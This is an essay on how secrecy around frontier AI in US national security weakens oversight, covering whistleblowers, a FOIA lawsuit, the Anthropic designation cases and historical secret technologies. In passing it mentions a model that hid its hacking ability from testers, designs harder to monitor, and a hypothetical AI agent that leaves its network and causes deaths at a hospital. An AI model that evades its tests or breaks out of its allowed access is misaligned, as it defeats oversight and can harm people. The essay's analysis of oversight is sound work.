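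They answered with a public letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that they had acted within the company's norms, and that rules for the investigation were still taking shape as it went on. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
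- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that senior OpenAI staff knew about the work.

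OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and denied that it was abandoning its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

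Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set the messaging app Signal to delete their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also had other reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they deny being the source of an article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor.

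Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about privacy. A model design can be a valuable trade secret, and a company may reasonably dismiss someone who gives it away. But OpenAI has not published the rules it says the researchers broke or examples of what they shared, so other employees can't tell what to avoid. The researchers' main complaint was that conduct the company had considered normal a month earlier could now get people fired.

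SB 53 might not have helped. It does not protect reports to METR or Redwood Research, so it would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR, even if he was dismissed because of them. It could cover concerns that the three had raised with managers, but the three would have to show that those concerns contributed to the decision.

The three would be in a much worse position if the information were classified. They published four pages in their own defence about a week after the news broke, but a contractor who lost a clearance over a classified model might be unable to say publicly what the disagreement was about.

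Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. The Democrats were in the minority party, and OpenAI had no obligation to make the promise.

### Do the official channels work?

Defenders of internal and inspector-general channels argue that an employee can use them without giving away a real secret. An employee who knows only some of the facts may misunderstand a finding, but a cleared inspector can read the whole test record, demand related documents and question the people involved. A journalist would see only what the employee brought, and might unknowingly publish a detail that helps an attacker. In the example of the model that hid its hacking ability, an inspector could order a second test without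 anyone outside the government learning how the model evaded the first.

The argument depends on someone acting on the complaint. OpenAI told Axios that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The warning reached people who could have acted on it, and a hotline would not have required them to change the schedule.

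Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had a similar complaint in 2024. He had warned the board in a memo that the company was not protecting its model weights and methods well enough against Chinese spies. By his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), human resources gave him an official warning for sending the memo and later told him it was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again. The same post says the main official reason for his dismissal was a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers. He says the memo counted against him even though it asked for more secrecy and went to the body responsible for the company.

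Some AI staff are not afraid to speak up. The three researchers' letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than reporting a specific secret alone, so the number is little evidence of how many employees would report one.

The limited evidence on the intelligence agencies' own channels would give little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to come forward. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished internal review of 190 complaints of retaliation at six agencies. Investigators sided with the whistleblower in only one, and that case took 742 days. Some of the other complaints were surely unfounded, and the review predates some of the current safeguards. It also measured protection from retaliation rather than whether anyone fixed the original problem.

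Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, first raised concerns about a wasteful surveillance programme through official channels. He went to his superiors and congressional staff, and helped the Pentagon's inspector general with a classified audit that largely supported the criticism. Drake later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

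The channel worked better in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. But the inspector general told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. Congress has since authorized inspectors general to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

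The complaint reached Congress because the inspector general was willing to defy his superiors, and Trump dismissed him the following April. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 more inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who fears dismissal may still pursue a report that a model deceived its testers, since the agency's leaders would probably want to know. It would be much riskier to pursue a report that those leaders were misusing the model.

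## Can legislatures, courts and the public still check those who control secret AI?

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies for the framework under which officials review frontier models before release. It also asked who takes part, on what terms, and what legal authority the government relies on. Some of its questions concerned GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for coordinating with AI companies to repair software flaws, which the White House announced in July.

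### What the lawsuit produced

No agency had released a record by the end of August, so Protect Democracy sued. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the rules around the classified cyber test but expressly excludes the test itself. A White House official had told reporters that the rules were unclassified but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The lawyers also asked for a quick response, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may involve another decision under the secret rules. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), only one agency, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, addressed the substance of the request, and it said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Such delays are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*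 reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one.

In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce the key documents anyway. On 30 October the cyber director's office said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and was withholding every page. It supplied a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny published the details.

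| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications.

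According to the index, the 28 messages identify partners "cleared" for early access, and the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. So the companies apparently proposed their own customers and officials approved them. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group, which suggests that the government did more than learn those partners' names. But the index doesn't name the model, and the message could equally concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government was allowing selected users to access again at about the same time.

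The government offered only the draft order as a record of its legal authority. The list does not include a separate legal opinion on the framework, if officials wrote one, or any record of the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE.

Some of the exemptions look weak. The White House official's remark in August is hard to reconcile with Exemption 1, unless the official was wrong or someone classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a member of the public has asked for it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. Exemption 5 also seems ill-suited to a finished policy. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use it to hide the rules they apply. In 2001 the Court held that it doesn't normally cover documents shared with outsiders who are pursuing their own interests, and officials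 have already gone through the framework with several AI companies.

The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names. A customer list is ordinary confidential business information, and a thief could use a list of everyone who has a powerful hacking model to decide whom to steal it from.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. A judge may read the records in private and decide independently whether the exemptions apply. In practice, judges give a lot of weight to an agency's sworn explanation of why something must stay classified.

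Legislators have not been able to see the framework either. When Protect Democracy sued, Congress was deciding whether to extend the 2015 cybersecurity law, whose legal protections for companies that share information were due to lapse on 30 September. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections. Congress was therefore being asked to prolong a programme whose terms it had not seen, and the government later cited the same law as a reason to withhold the framework. A California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley supported the suit in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026). California's legislature was considering its own AI standards, also without having seen the federal ones.

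In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. In October, two Democratic senators demanded to know how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Officials can ignore such letters. A subpoena, or a refusal to renew a law or a budget, would be harder to ignore but generally needs a majority.

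### Why AI makes secret programmes harder to oversee

Even if a court ordered the framework's release, outsiders would still not know how agencies use the models that pass through it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this the "double black box" because classification hides what national security agencies do, and officials who rely on AI to make a decision may not understand how it reached its recommendation. Deeks writes in Just Security that the Defense Department already uses AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets.

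The public can't supervise classified work, so it relies on people who can see some of it and are supposed to object when something is wrong. Deeks calls them secrecy surrogates, and the traditional ones are congressional committees, courts, inspectors general, whistleblowers and the agencies' own lawyers. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how AI affects their work.

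Agency lawyers matter most because few secret operations reach a court. A lawyer can ask an analyst why a name is on a target list. If a model put it there, the lawyer may not know which facts it relied on, or whether a contractor trained it on data that the government needed a warrant to collect. Engineers now make many of the choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make, often without seeing them as legal choices. Even with simpler technology, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how certain surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the secret court that supervises their use.

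Congressional committees have trouble getting access to secret programmes and understanding the technical ones. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, also interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. Judges see few cases, know little about the technology and tend to defer to the executive. Inspectors general usually have to establish who made a bad decision, but the blame may be spread among the officer who followed the system's recommendation, the office that bought the system and the company that trained it. FOIA, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, doesn't apply to the company.

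AI could also make some oversight easier. An inspector can run a model on the same case many times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human official. Models can also leave far fuller records than people do, as METR's investigators found when they read OpenAI's transcripts. But the agency has to keep those records and the version of the model it used, and the inspector needs staff who can test the model and interpret the records.

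Deeks also hopes for help from less traditional surrogates, including foreign allies, American states and technology companies. Companies have expertise and often own something the government needs, so they can set conditions. Anthropic tried to set conditions in 2026, and the government's response led to litigation in two courts.

### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

Accounts of how American judges treat military secrets usually start with a lawsuit over a plane crash. In October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements.

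The Air Force refused, saying it couldn't release the report without seriously hampering national security. The trial judge offered to read the documents in private. When the government refused that too, the judge treated its negligence as established and awarded damages. In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three, without any justice having read the report.

The court recognised what lawyers now call the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must formally claim it after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The more a litigant needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can overcome the privilege, and the judge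 shouldn't insist on reading the document. The court thought the widows' need was limited because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead engineers found it on the internet in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. It described mistakes by the crew and concluded that the plane had not been safe to fly, because the Air Force had never fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to prevent engine fires. The families went back to court and alleged fraud. They lost in 2005, when a federal appeals court held that the Air Force could honestly have feared that releasing the report would reveal how a B-29 worked. That may be true, but the report would also have helped the widows prove negligence,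 and no judge had weighed their need for it against the risk of releasing it.

If an agency's AI agent left its assigned network, shut down a hospital's computers and caused several deaths, the victims' families would want the agent's transcripts and pre-deployment test results. Those records could well contain attack methods worth protecting. They might also show that managers had overruled engineers' warnings about the agent's behaviour, much as the accident report withheld in *Reynolds* showed that the plane was missing a heat shield. A judge who read the records could separate the attack methods from the evidence of such failures, but under *Reynolds* the judge could also decide, from a sworn statement alone, not to read them.

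Suing the company that supplied the agent might not help. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a case against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly helped the CIA fly prisoners to secret jails. The government wasn't a defendant, but it intervened to claim the state secrets privilege, and the court concluded that the case couldn't go ahead without risking the disclosure of secrets.

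### Two courts and one designation

The Anthropic dispute is a test of how judges act when nearly everything is public. Anthropic allowed military use of its Claude models but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in his department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

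The government used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. A federal district court in California heard Anthropic's challenges to the designation under section 3252 of title 10 and to other measures against it. The company had to challenge the government's use of section 4713 of title 41 separately in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief there.

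The California judge, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against them in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Lin asked for the evidence behind these decisions and found the record "slim". She called the actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarised the finding as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

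The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military buys vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court ruled 2–1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could be such a risk.

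The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they applied different laws and Lin was judging a much wider ban. A claim that the military must avoid a supplier is easier to believe about the military's own systems than about, say, a defence contractor's payroll. But Lin tested the security claim against the documents and treated the thin record as a reason for doubt, while the D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to accept the department's own judgement of what was dangerous.

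The majority's reasoning could apply to nearly every AI developer, because nearly all of them can alter their models. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.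 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer reasonably argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations, but agrees with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

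The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it less likely that companies will act as surrogates, as Deeks hopes. A company that sets conditions now risks losing Pentagon work and may not get much help from that court. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to sue because it knew what the government had done and when, could say so publicly, and could afford two lawsuits.

### How hidden rules could favour somebody

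A company that loses out under the review framework might not know any of this. The following two cases are invented, and there is no evidence that anything like them has happened.

Two firms sell accounting software to hospitals. Officials clear the first as a trusted partner, and it gets a new model six weeks before the public. It repairs the flaws in its own product and learns how many the model can find in a product like its rival's. The second firm loses two large contracts because its software looks less safe. It can't complain, because it doesn't know that its competitor had the model. If it hears a rumour and asks for the list of partners, the government can cite Exemption 4 to refuse. If it sues, it has to show that officials treated it unfairly under criteria it has never seen, and the government may claim that the criteria are a state secret.

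In the second case, officials give the election offices of ten states early access so that the offices can protect their voter databases. Nine of the ten states have governors from the president's party. Those nine may have applied first, an official may have drawn up the list from their own phone contacts with no partisan aim, or the favoritism may be deliberate. The other states can't tell which explanation is right, and their voters don't know about the imbalance.

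Publishing the criteria and the number of applicants would help a great deal in both cases, even if the names stayed secret. It would also help honest officials, who currently have no way to prove they were fair.

### The exclusion in Europe's AI Act

The European Union has a general AI law, which the United States lacks, but it does not cover national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so it also covers private contractors working for an intelligence service. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments were unwilling to give up that responsibility in a product-safety law.

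The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary crime, the act applies to that use. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the duties on frontier developers apply to general-purpose models. A company that sells such models in Europe must test the most capable ones and report serious incidents to the European Commission, even if an army is among its customers. But the Commission probably won't learn how a model behaves after a defence ministry has built it into a classified system.

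The exclusion removes duties to assess, document and report, but it doesn't require secrecy. It leaves oversight of each country's agencies to that country's own parliament, courts and inspectors, which vary in strength. Europeans have little say over how a neighbouring state uses a model, even though they could be harmed if it uses the model badly.

### Do secret programmes stay secret?

Jack Goldsmith thinks accounts like this one underrate the checks on a president. In 2003 and 2004 he ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that after the attacks of September 2001, reporters, human-rights lawyers, inspectors general, judges and government lawyers watched the presidency more closely than in any earlier war and forced it to change course.

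In 2002 Goldsmith's office had secretly advised that only extreme pain counted as torture. Someone leaked the memo to the press in June 2004, and Goldsmith withdrew it within days. In November 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA was holding prisoners in secret jails abroad. In September 2006 President George W. Bush admitted it and moved 14 of the prisoners to Guantánamo Bay, a few months after the Supreme Court had struck down his planned military tribunals. All these programmes were highly classified, but outsiders still found out enough to fight them.

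They also took between two and four years to do it. A government can still reverse a detention policy after that long, though the prisoners can't get the years back, but frontier AI goes through several generations of models in two years. Leaks also require someone willing to talk, and a programme of secret jails involves many people who might, including pilots, guards, doctors and foreign officials. Deeks suspects that AI makes leaks a weaker check, and Daniel Kokotajlo expects so few people to run a secret AI project that hardly anyone could leak it.

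In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that someone is keeping something from them and can roughly guess what it is. He calls it deep if a small group of similar people hides even its existence. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. Outsiders can contest a shallow secret by asking for the documents, suing, questioning officials or voting against them. They can't contest a deep secret because they don't know it exists, and a small group of like-minded people is also more likely to miss its own mistakes.

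By this measure, the review framework is a shallow secret. Its existence, title, length and date are public, and several companies know what is in it. The lawsuit made it shallower still, because the government listed the records instead of trying a Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist. The models that officials reportedly rejected in private, if there were any, were a much deeper secret, because until December nobody outside knew to ask about them. A company's unreleased models can be just as deep a secret.

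Pozen doesn't think leaks make up the difference. The government condemns leaks fiercely, but *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) notes that it had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press. Pozen argues that senior officials rely on leaks themselves, to promote a policy or test the public's reaction, and that reporters would stop trusting those leaks if the government punished every unauthorised one. So the government can keep a good deal of control over what comes out even when leaks are frequent. An official who wants credit for stopping a dangerous model may well tell a reporter, but has every reason to keep quiet about stopping a model as a favour to a rival developer.

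## What does the record of earlier secret technologies show?

Secrecy about frontier AI is so new that the best evidence on its long-term effects comes from older technologies. This section compares six cases: a Soviet power reactor, an American programme that collected telephone records, an encryption chip, wartime measurements of graphite, the US Navy's reactors and the first atomic bomb. It covers whom the secrecy kept out, what insiders missed or abused, whether the adversary learned the secret anyway, and how the truth came out.

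### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

Operators slow a nuclear reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, most rods had graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase power at the bottom of the core.

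Engineers observed this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, which exploded on 26 April 1986. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which includes a report by Soviet investigators, the reactor's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous, and the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and proposed that operators should never fully withdraw more than 150 rods. Even that limit would have allowed dangerous arrangements of the rods, and nobody imposed it. Many engineers apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

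A written warning did reach Chernobyl. Forgotten Chernobyl, an enthusiasts' website, describes a letter that Ignalina's operators sent in February 1984 to Moscow and several plants, including Chernobyl. The letter used postbox numbers that hid the recipients' addresses. But the operators on duty in 1986 didn't understand the danger. They knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but thought this was only to keep the power evenly spread. They also didn't know what had caused an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975.

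In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl disaster by breaking the rules. They left out the flaw in the control rods, although the Soviet government's own commission had received reports of some of the design defects by early June. Nuclear professionals abroad largely endorsed the Soviet account, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Foreign analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures. Some couldn't, so they looked for another cause and worked out that the rods could have added to the surge. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

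Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty at Chernobyl, spent four years in prison. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) blamed the reactor's design alone. The IAEA's safety advisers still think the operators made serious mistakes, and they aren't certain that the control rods set off the explosion, but they call it "reprehensible" that such a design flaw had gone uncorrected for so long.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. The IAEA blames poor communication, a weak regulator and a general neglect of safety, and does not single out classification. The designers already had the information they needed, but nobody independent could make them act on it. The Soviet investigators found that the shutdown system violated nine articles of the country's own reactor safety rules, and the IAEA's advisers think an independent technical review would surely have exposed the defects. Keeping the flaw secret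 also gave the Soviet Union no military advantage, since a rival could hardly have used it.

### The NSA's telephone records

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start from a number they had reason to link to terrorism and follow its contacts for three steps. If every telephone had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, one starting number would have led to a million.

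In May 2006 the government obtained approval for the programme from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. The judge gave no written explanation for accepting that nearly everyone's calls were relevant. Congress had renewed section 215 two months earlier, after a public debate in which nobody mentioned the plan to use it this way.

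The judges relied on the NSA's description of the programme, which was wrong. In January 2009 Justice Department officials learned that an automated system was comparing each day's new records with a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The NSA's director explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

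Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents about the programme to the press, and the first story appeared in June 2013. In August a judge of the court issued its first opinion explaining why the programme was legal, more than seven years after the court first approved it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, investigated and published its findings in January 2014. Its chairman summarised them for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

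The board concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Calling everybody's records "relevant" would leave the word without any limit.
- The law covered records that a company already had, but the NSA was demanding new ones every day.
- The law allowed the FBI to obtain records, not the NSA.

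The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board accepted that the records gave investigators some extra leads and helped show when foreign plots had no American connection. It recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed with that recommendation and with part of the legal analysis. Congress ended the programme in 2015.

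The board found no evidence of deliberate abuse. Officials may therefore have acted in good faith while running, for years, a programme with a doubtful legal basis and little benefit. The board also worried that a less scrupulous government might use the records, for instance, to blackmail or harass people. A few members of Congress knew about the programme but couldn't discuss it openly with the colleagues whose votes they needed.

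It is unclear how much the secrecy concealed from terrorists. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records, so a careful adversary already had reason to avoid the telephone. The legal argument and the programme's poor results, which mattered most to voters and judges, stayed secret for another seven years.

The oversight board had full access to classified material and still published a detailed report within about seven months of the leak. But it had been in no position to act sooner, because although Congress had made it an independent agency in 2007, its first full-time chairman, Medine, took office only five days before the stories began.

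### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, an encryption chip that would keep telephone calls private from everyone except investigators with legal authority to listen. Each call would carry an encrypted copy of its key, which the government could decrypt. The cryptographer Matt Blaze explains in his retrospective, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, that this would let the government decrypt the call easily, however strong the encryption was.

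The NSA designed the cipher (the method of scrambling messages) and classified it. The chip resisted attempts to take it apart. A small team of outside experts examined the cipher under government rules and found it sound, but other cryptographers had to take their word for it.

Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype device that used the US government's Escrowed Encryption Standard, and he was not paid for the work. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he described how users could keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access. The flaw was in the method of passing the key to investigators, and he could find it without knowing how the secret cipher worked.

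The government played down the discovery. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST 1994) replied that the technology met its basic aim of combining secure communication with lawful wiretaps. Dorothy Denning, a member of the expert team, also doubted that the flaw undermined Clipper, but thought it was good to know about.

The classified cipher turned out to be good. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, academic cryptographers could break only weakened versions. The insiders had done well on the cipher, which they had examined most closely, but Blaze, an outsider, found a mistake in the system around it. This supports letting several teams test an AI model even when none of them can see its weights. It is weaker evidence that such tests are enough, since Blaze would not have found a flaw that showed up only in the secret design.

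The flaw did little practical harm. Blaze found it before many people used the chip, and there is no public sign that criminals or foreign agents exploited it. Clipper failed commercially, largely because the public didn't want encryption that the government held a key to.

### The graphite measurements of 1940

The Clipper design was secret even from most people who could have improved it. The physicists who withheld research on uranium in 1940 tried to avoid this problem. They knew a uranium reactor would need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a promising choice. That spring, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson of Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons.

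Their colleague Leo Szilard asked them not to publish the figure because he feared that Germany would use it. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the danger, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming that one would happen. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Fermi lost his temper at the request but eventually agreed when a senior Columbia physicist asked him to keep quiet.

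In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite made by Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, a much scarcer moderator, and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement of carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute the idea that Bothe's error misled Germany. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data.

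| Material | Absorption, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Purest American graphite used in the first reactor | 4.1 |
| Siemens graphite | 7.7 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, by a German estimate of 1940 | 7.8 |

Bothe's value of 9.2 for the Siemens graphite was too high, but the correct value was still so close to the limit that a reactor made from this graphite would have been impractically large. The graphite's main impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The Americans solved the problem when they found unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had no such source and was short of coke for making steel. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

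If Park and colleagues are right, withholding the figure probably made little difference, though publishing it might have helped the Germans a little. The American value of 3.0 matched a prediction by Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German programme, so the Germans would have learned from it early on that impurities were the problem. They would still have had to find better coke.

An earlier failure to keep research secret gives stronger support for secrecy. In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade physicists in several countries to withhold their results on chain reactions. A team in Paris refused, partly because it thought the news was already out, and in April published an estimate of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. Scientists in Germany and Britain then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

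By the summer of 1940, American physicists had set up a voluntary review system without the government. A committee led by Gregory Breit read papers on fission before journals printed them and sent the sensitive ones only to selected researchers. Breit promised to publish these papers later with their original dates so that the scientists would get credit. Many of the papers still reached people who could spot mistakes. But the French and British teams apparently did not get the carbon figure, and they too preferred heavy water.

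In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in an American journal that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. No American responded, and this silence helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States had a large secret project. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could alert its rivals to secret work in the same way.

The government itself ended the secrecy in August 1945. Its official history of the bomb, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, mentions the carbon measurements of 1940.

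### The US Navy's reactors

The US naval reactor programme is the best example of a secret technology with a good safety record. By 2003 it had developed 27 reactor designs, put reactors in 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years, according to NASA (2003). The Navy reports no reactor accident in that time. Two of its nuclear submarines sank with their crews in the 1960s, but the Navy does not blame a reactor accident for either loss. Investigators thought that flooding on one of them, the *Thresher*, had probably caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to surface.

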